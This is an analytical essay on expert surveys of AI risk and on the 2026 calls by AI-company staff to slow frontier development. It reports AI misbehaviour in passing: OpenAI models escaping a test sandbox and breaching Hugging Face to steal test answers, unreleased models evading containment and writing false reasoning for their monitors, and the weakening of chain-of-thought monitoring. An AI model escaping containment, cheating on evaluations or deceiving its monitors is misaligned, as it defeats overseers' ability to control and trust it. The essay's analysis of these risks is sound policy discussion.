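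However, at least 43% of the people who considered AGI inevitable did not endorse maximum speed. The 29% who did endorse it could make up at most 57% of that group, even if they all held that belief. Although believers were keener on speed as a group, they were also more likely than non-believers to name existential risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) as their main worry. Still, only 5% of believers did so, compared with 1% of non-believers.

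With 4,260 answers, the margin of error on the 40% is about 1.5 percentage points, but the low response rate adds far more uncertainty. If 5.6% of the invited researchers who reject maximum speed took part and 3.7% of everyone else did, the survey would show 40% disagreeing when the true share was 31%. A two-point difference in response rates is plausible for a long email questionnaire, and researchers who reject maximum speed could just as easily have been the less likely group to respond.

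### What worried the researchers most

The open question read "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and drew 3,718 answers. According to Responsible AI UK, the team tried automated methods of sorting them but found that reading them and assigning codes by hand captured more of the variety. Ananya Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. The final list has fifty codes. These are the four most common, followed by four others that bear on loss of control or pace:

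| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing employment |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
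| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Speed | 1.6% | Rapid development of ever larger models |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% | Progress stalling or pausing |

The team's "malicious use" code is much closer than its "misuse" code to meaning harm that people do on purpose, but the boundary between the two is blurry. The sample answer for "misuse" calls AI "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", and "the wrong hands" suggests that the respondent was thinking of people with bad intentions. If every answer under "misuse" were about intentional harm, the share for such harm would be up to 20.5% instead of 10.6%.

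Fears about loss of control pose a similar problem because the team split them across several codes. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, and the coders filed this under "disempowerment" rather than "existential risk". The headline figure of 3% therefore leaves out some people with closely related fears.

Adding codes together gives only an upper limit, since one answer could receive several codes (the fifty shares add up to about 137%). Malicious use, manipulation and fraud together come to at most 13%, compared with at most 7% for existential risk and alignment. Including "misuse" and misinformation raises the first limit to 32%, and including disempowerment, advanced AI and general fears about safety raises the second to 12%. Misuse probably has the larger share under either grouping, as it did in the Cybernews survey, but neither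 total is close to the majority that Cybernews found.

Much of that difference could come from the form of the question. The UCL survey also asked the same researchers to choose from a list of concerns. Tech Brew reports that 77% picked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% a rise in cybercrime and 47% a loss of social interaction. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so people could choose several. Only 8.8% mentioned misinformation in the open answers. A list reminds people of concerns they share but would not have thought of when answering an open question.

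Cybernews may well have had its 103 specialists choose from a list of risks. If it had instead asked them for one worry in their own words, and they had answered as UCL's researchers did, only about 11 would have described malicious use, and no risk would have been named by a majority.

The same caution applies to O'Donovan and colleagues' statement that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks". It is accurate if it means that 3% put these risks first, but it doesn't mean that the other 97% are unconcerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that, when asked directly, more than three-quarters of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A researcher could agree with this without putting existential risks first. "Catastrophic" is broader than "existential", and it is easier to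 agree that researchers should be concerned about a risk than to call it one's greatest worry.

Hardly any of the researchers surveyed in 2024 volunteered the pace of AI as their main worry. About 60 wrote about speed and about 37 feared that progress would stall, whereas 40% rejected maximum speed when the team asked about it. Tech Brew points out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so the researchers' priorities may have changed since.

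### Whether to ask researchers for forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys like AI Impacts'. Most earlier surveys asked researchers for the probability of a catastrophe or the date when AI would pass some threshold. The UCL team argues that such questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that the results hide the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science. Researchers who build an AI system learn a good deal about how it works, but not necessarily about how governments, criminals and markets will respond to it over thirty years.

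There is good evidence, some of it described by AI Impacts, that these probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the chance of human extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual format. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one study with this result. It also argues that someone who meant a minuscule chance, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would have typed 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This reasonably defends the claim that researchers see a real risk, but it gives little support to the exact figure of 5%. AI Impacts says that such forecasts should serve only as rough estimates.

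The complaint about masking diversity is less convincing. A median hides disagreement, but the full set of answers shows it, and the 2023 answers ranged widely. An open question can also hide disagreement, because two people who both write "existential risk" get the same code even if one puts the chance at 1% and the other at 60%.

The UCL team also asked for a forecast, since agreeing that AGI is inevitable is a very confident prediction. That prediction has no date and no definition of AGI, so if AGI has not arrived by 2060, a respondent who called it inevitable can still say that it is coming. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 at least gives later researchers something to check. Asking for dates and probabilities can therefore expose false claims to knowledge, including those made by experts.

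Without forecasts, a survey also can't separate how likely people think a harm is from how bad they think it would be. Likelihood matters for a slowdown because someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe may have a strong reason to delay AI, but would have no such reason if they thought catastrophe was impossible.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already betting on a guess about the benefits and harms. If it doesn't ask a large number of relatively well-informed people for their guesses, it will rely on the unstated guesses of whoever decides. This argument holds even if researchers are poor forecasters, as long as they are no worse than the officials who would otherwise be guessing. Grace also sees a use for surveys in answering the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which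 probabilities from thousands of researchers can refute. UCL's 3% shows that some do worry, but it doesn't show how common the concern is among those who wrote about something else.

The choice of questions can change the whole impression a survey leaves. AI Impacts has now published its own 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title goes on to call advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The UCL team concluded from answers collected in the same year that AI and its researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests. The two populations overlap, since authors at the leading conferences commonly also post their papers on arXiv.

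Both conclusions could be true of the same people. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5% or more. If the researchers UCL surveyed held similar views, more than nine in ten of those who put the chance that high named something other than existential risk as their greatest worry.

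## The calls for a slowdown from inside the AI companies in 2026

Most of the researchers in UCL's survey worked in universities, and they answered two years before the acceleration that Amodei describes. In the summer and autumn of 2026, people who build frontier AI began to speak publicly about its pace. They chose to speak, so their statements are poor evidence of how common their views are. But they gave their reasons, which surveys seldom collect.

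Anthropic made the first call in early June, when it urged developers to slow or suspend their work, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes research from the same month in which Anthropic argued that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its own software. She also describes the start of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the breach days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

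### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Its signatories use a single sentence to ask the US government for tools to pace "automated AI development", which is narrower than frontier AI. The request would not cover a powerful new model that a company's staff designed and trained with little help from AI. The signatories don't ask any company to slow down now, and they don't name a speed limit, a date or an event that should trigger a slowdown.

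Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". Some signatories do want more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the statement's website that people must coordinate to slow the race down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

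OpenAI's management was comfortable with the letter, so employees who signed it were not rebelling against the company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the company had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a company statement that places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

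### Why the signatures don't give a percentage

Expressing the 1,386 signatures as a percentage requires deciding who could have signed. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* lists Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral AI among the signatories' employers, along with the better-known laboratories. Most Amazon employees don't work on frontier AI. The signatories make up 28% of frontier AI staff if 5,000 people across all these companies count as such, and 1.4% if 100,000 do.

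On the first day, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic. Anyone who knew the size of its staff could work out what share had signed. That share would not measure how many employees agreed with the request, because nobody could sign against it and some people may have signed to please Amodei and the other Anthropic founders on the list.

A list of signatures is also a poor record of changes in opinion. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatories on 29 July and 215 more by 19 September. The new signatories may have been persuaded by events since July, or they may have heard of it late. A repeated survey could have shown a fall in support, but a list like this hardly ever shrinks, even if support falls.

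The names of the signatories are more informative than their number, because they show that senior people inside the AI companies also want the means to slow AI down. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

### One week in September

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training models with more and more computing power. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards that developers must meet before going further. He wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. But he also wrote that OpenAI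 was steering its research towards self-improving AI, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies are under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who see the dangers keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

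Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster within a century was 5%. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. AI Impacts found no such pattern among its most cited or most experienced respondents, but Marks could still be right about his colleagues, because rank in a company is different from standing in a field.

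Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and proposed three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

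Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed publicly within hours. So did Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Altman also promised outside oversight similar to Anthropic's. They all thought development should be slower, but they did not agree on how much slower or on who would measure it.

### Is AI automating AI research?

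The case for a coordinated slowdown has four premises, each open to dispute: that AI is starting to automate AI research, that oversight is falling behind, that no company can slow down alone, and that governments can get companies to slow down together.

One of the few published figures for the first premise comes from OpenAI, whose research organisation uses 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. How much this speeds up research depends on how much an agent contributes in a day. If it contributes a tenth as much as a researcher, output rises by 31%. If it contributes as much as a researcher, output roughly quadruples. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and running more agents leaves less of it available.

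Critics suspect commercial motives. A company that says its product is about to improve itself also tells investors the product is valuable, and strict rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose the rules they ask for. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

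Coxon is the best counterexample to the charge of hype. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. His case doesn't clear the people who stayed, but a financial interest is a reason to check a claim and doesn't make it false. For example, the breach of Hugging Face was real whatever OpenAI's motives, and Hugging Face noticed it first.

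### Is oversight falling behind?

OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki explains that this works because OpenAI rewards only the results of the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. He reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

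Pachocki's essay also contains the best objection to his conclusion, which is that a slowdown could delay the remedies for AI's dangers along with the dangers themselves. Past progress in safety came with advances in capability. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only when models learned to reason in writing. He considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than the model before it. He also thinks people will need powerful AI to defend computer systems against attacks by other AI, whether a criminal or the AI itself starts them.

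Amodei replies that today's models are already good enough to learn from. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. The disagreement depends on how much of the remaining safety work researchers can do with current models, since much of the extra time would be wasted if most of that work requires stronger ones. Neither man estimates the share. Pachocki recommends both directing automated research at safety and slowing down whenever safety falls behind.

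### Can a company slow down alone?

According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), one complaint about the July statement was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The complaint has some merit, since OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. It also slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August. Anthropic said at the time that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. But Astra came out on 3 September, so OpenAI's example shows only that a company can accept a delay of weeks, while Amodei wants a year or two.

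Whether a company would hold back for that long depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 to a company, tying with its rival is worth 6, and finishing behind is worth 0. Suppose also that it would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If both companies are going slowly and one speeds up, it gains 4. If speeding up adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, the expected loss is only 2, so the company races.

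If speeding up adds 10 points to the danger, the expected loss is 10, and the company does better to stay slow as long as its rival does too. Once the rival is racing, much of the danger exists anyway, so joining in might add only 3 points, for an expected loss of 3. Joining also saves the company from finishing behind, a benefit worth 6. So even a company that is afraid of the race joins it if it doesn't trust its rival to stay slow.

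A company that puts the added risk at 10 points needs proof that its rivals are going slowly, while one that puts it at 2 points needs a regulator who can punish it. Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators matters for the second company. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Amodei has partly accepted this, since he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company.

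### Could governments coordinate a slowdown?

Any agreement needs a measure of speed. In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better, so a limit would set a value that no company may go below until some condition is met.

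Perplexity is a single number that an auditor can calculate, but it doesn't measure much of what a model can do. Developers also train models by trial and error on difficult tasks, which can make the models much better at hacking or research without improving their prediction of ordinary text. A company could also evade the limit by submitting a weakened model for testing, unless evaluators inside the company could see the real one. The measure is relevant to one worry in Pachocki's September essay, that models with better initial training on text can do more without visible reasoning.

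Verification is much harder between rival countries, because neither is likely to let the other's inspectors read its code. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) therefore covers methods that one country can use alone as well as those that need both. Inspection is easier because frontier training uses a lot of computing power. Pachocki writes that advances in algorithms also tend to depend on access to computing power. Inspectors who counted chips and watched large data centres could miss a more efficient algorithm, but they would probably notice an attempt to train a much larger model.

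The US government's main objection to a slowdown is competition from China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned. This is a good argument against an unconditional American pause, but a weaker one against an agreement that binds both countries, or against slowing down a little while the US is well ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the US has other ways to restrain China.

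One of those ways is export controls, which keep advanced chips out of China but also make it harder to win support there for an agreement. The leading American company proposed a slowdown while also wanting to restrict China's chips, and a Chinese official might reasonably see that as a plan to stay ahead. There was little sign of Chinese enthusiasm. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the response of the public and the industry to Anthropic's June appeal had fallen short of the company's expectations, though Beijing could take a different view from academics.

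Enforcement could also require a lot of surveillance. To enforce a ban on large training runs, a government must know who owns large numbers of AI chips and what they are running on them. At present it could concentrate on a few very large data centres. But if better methods halved the number of chips needed for a dangerous model each year, a rule that at first covered only clusters of 100,000 chips would have to cover clusters of about 3,000 after five years. Many ordinary companies could own clusters of that size, so the government would be monitoring much ordinary computing. This is a serious problem for a stop with no set end. A slowdown of a year or two would end before the monitoring had to spread so far, although governments sometimes keep powers for longer than planned.

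### The doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. This is a more advanced form of the problem Pachocki described in September. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

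Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, so Mills was probably not passing on one person's grievance. But they can't establish how many people "many employees" refers to, because people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who are content, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would slow releases, but not necessarily development. A company could use a powerful unreleased model to build the next one faster, while the public saw less progress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

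### Where governments stood by early December

The Trump administration publicly opposed heavy regulation but had already intervened in several model releases. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. In early August, the government introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models. After Amodei's September essay, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

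The White House later moved closer to parts of Amodei's plan. Amodei wrote in November that the White House, in its Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also welcomed its steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't commit either of them to slowing AI development.

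Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the July statement and also called for mandatory rules (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). A bipartisan bill raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

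Amodei's November essay outlined a federal law with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. He wanted the law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz, writing on 2 December, agreed with him about the states but thought Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". The speed limit was still a proposal. The voluntary review and the summer's restrictions applied to the release of finished models, so companies could still train the next ones as fast as they liked.

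## Expert rankings of AI risks: human misuse and loss of control

Most of the Cybernews specialists named human misuse as the main risk, whereas the company employees who spoke out in 2026 worried mostly about losing control of their own models. Two other groups of experts, in surveys published in 2026, also ranked misuse at or near the top. In one of those surveys, misuse leads only narrowly, and its lead depends on how the researchers separated harm by people using AI from harm by AI systems themselves.

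### The 272 risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. The lead researchers work at MIT's FutureTech research group and at the University of Queensland in Australia. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

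The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in repeated rounds and see each other's answers in between. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October and November they saw anonymous charts of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the group by reputation. But people may still move their ratings towards the middle simply because it is the middle, so agreement at the end of a Delphi study is weaker evidence than the same agreement among experts who answered independently.

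For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average chances of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks:

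| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The half-point gap between the top two categories is not meaningful, since the 95% interval for each is more than nine points wide. These categories also overlap, so their near-tie is not a comparison of misuse with loss of control. Saeri and colleagues explain that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system is able to do, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or spreading copies of itself, regardless of who or what causes the harm. An AI that helps a terrorist make a bioweapon could belong in both.

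Misalignment is closer to loss of control. Misuse leads it by about four points, which is also small for estimates this uncertain.

Misuse had a clearer lead when the team asked every expert to choose, from all 24 risks, the three that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, on 26.8% of lists, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities had 21.6%, and misalignment didn't make the top five. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of lists, so even the top risk appeared only about twice as often as that.

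In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, puts cyberattacks and weapons development first among the experts' priorities and doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. Someone who read only this would think misuse alone ranked first.

The probabilities are high compared with the 5% median for extinction in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but "catastrophic" is a much lower bar than extinction. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the probabilities of the 24 risks can't be added up to get a total, because the risks overlap.

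The sample probably over-represents experts who are worried about AI. Some nominated themselves through a public form, and of the 826 whom the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. This could inflate every figure in the table without changing the order much. The order is less reliable for another reason. Experts rated only risks in their own areas, with between 34 and 163 people rating each risk, so those who put weapons at 21% were partly different people from those who put misalignment at 17%.

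### The national security practitioners

Misuse had a much larger lead in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 US national security practitioners. When they ranked the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included "adversarial misuse" (for example, biological and cyber weapons) and 51% included automated disinformation. Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" were each in the top three for 39%.

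This 72% isn't directly comparable with the 26.8% in the Delphi study as a measure of concern about misuse. Saeri and colleagues split misuse into three categories (weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, and fraud) and listed them with 21 other risks. Dividing misuse this way leaves fewer votes for each category. The Institute also showed its answers to everyone in the same order, which can favour the first one.

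The practitioners took loss of control seriously too. The Institute asked them for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, meaning that half the respondents gave that probability or a higher one. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so at least a quarter of respondents put the probability at 75% or higher. On its summary page, the Institute wrote that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur", which is a different claim. The share who thought loss of control more likely than not could be 33%, but the published figures show only that it was between a quarter and a half.

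Respondents saw a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI but still ranked misuse first. One reason is that many of them seem to expect a loss of control that people survive. Only 26% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050 at 10% or higher, and most put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%. The wording of the list of threats also matters. "Ceding agency" describes people gradually handing over decisions, so a respondent who feared an AI system breaking out of a laboratory might not have recognised that fear in the phrase.

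The survey's timing probably lowered the ranking of loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, days before OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. In the Institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the results.

### How a respondent's profession shapes the ranking

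Of the 111 practitioners, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Institute found them through its professional networks and suggestions from other participants. Their job is to think about what an enemy might do with a new technology, so it's unsurprising that they ranked the risk from an enemy first.

But the practitioners' answers may reflect the question they were asked as much as their profession. The Delphi experts came from universities, companies, governments and charities. MIT Sloan reports that when they considered national security as a sector, their biggest concerns were cyberattacks, weapons development, surveillance and hostile actors with capable AI. Civilians who think about national security apparently name the same dangers as officials. If the Institute had asked its practitioners about threats to humanity, some of them might have ranked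 loss of control higher.

*Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) describes a survey by the technology publisher O'Reilly in which security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks. Such leaks are usually careless rather than malicious, so if many of Cybernews's 103 specialists came from computer security, its misuse result could include worries about colleagues as well as criminals.

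Working closely with a technology can also make people less worried about it. In the survey's section on chemical and biological weapons, which 25 people answered, 33% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* quotes a commentator who found this surprising, because people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience agree much less about the risk. Perhaps those people know how hard the laboratory work is, or don't like to think of their own models as weapons. The security officials are biased toward worry, because people in their profession are rarely blamed for overestimating a threat.

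Field asked 111 AI experts in different jobs the same questions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of profession from the effect of the questions asked. The group was almost as small as the one Cybernews surveyed. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement with the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. The gap is large, but only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from the fellowship programme under which Field did the study. People also choose safety research because they are already worried, so their job may be a result of their opinion.

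### Why experts disagree

Field wanted to explain why some experts see a serious chance of catastrophe while others see almost none, and found that certain beliefs tend to go together. Experts who think of AI as a controllable tool tend to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Others think of advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

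Field didn't ask these experts to choose between misuse and loss of control, but the two outlooks suggest how they would answer. Someone who sees AI as a tool doesn't think it can turn against its user, so if they worry about AI at all, they will worry about the user or about accidents. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than AI destroying humanity. If many of the Cybernews specialists think of AI as a tool, that alone could produce a majority for misuse, even if they have never studied how criminals use AI.

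Field also asked how well the experts knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Another was scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

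Field takes these results to suggest that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence is fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence was associated with being less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that one answer accounts statistically for about 5% of the variation in the other. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

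The cause may also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field partly tested this by giving each participant a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or, for comparison, an ordinary news story about AI. The warnings hardly changed anyone's views. Five minutes of reading can't replace knowing a field, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear summary by a leading researcher should have had more effect. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, so those who did may also have been unusually interested in safety.

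Field asked the experts when people should build AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of those experts, 23% wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible, 28% chose "soon", 42% chose "eventually, but not soon" and 7% chose "never". Experts with the tool view preferred earlier dates than those with the other outlook. An expert who expects AGI in 2070 anyway can answer "not soon" without wanting anyone to slow down, so the 42% is not equivalent to the Cybernews figure for a slowdown, though the two look similar.

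### From misuse to a slowdown

If people who think of AI as a tool tend both to fear misuse and to want AGI soon, then fear of misuse may often go with opposition to a slowdown. Some evidence on this comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, which asked its practitioners how to balance the speed of AI development against safety. Of these, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards or strongly prioritised safety, and 29% leaned towards or strongly prioritised speed. The practitioners also named their top three threats, and 72% included misuse. Even if all of the safety-minded 32% were in that group, they would make up only about 44% of it, so most of the practitioners who feared misuse did not favour safety over speed.

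They may have been wrong not to. The misuse argument for a slowdown is that more capable systems enable worse misuse, and a slowdown would give people the time they need to build defences.

More capable systems make misuse worse only if they help attackers overcome whatever currently stops them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), creating a new pathogen today takes rare expertise, special equipment and years of failed experiments, and AI speeds up all of this. Several of the Institute's respondents doubted that better pathogen designs matter much, since an attacker still has to grow, store and spread the pathogen. If they are right, a model that can coach an amateur through the laboratory work adds far more danger than one that designs deadlier viruses.

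The claim that defences need time is the easiest to accept. A software company might release a fix in a day, but a hospital that runs its scanners on old software may take months to install it. When the Institute asked about gaps in defences against AI threats, speed of response came first, with 59%.

A slowdown would give defenders enough time only if they can start early enough. Suppose a model that can break into water utilities is due in 12 months, and the utilities need 18 months to replace their vulnerable software if they start now. They would be exposed for six months. If developers worked at half speed, the model would arrive after 24 months, when the software had already been replaced.

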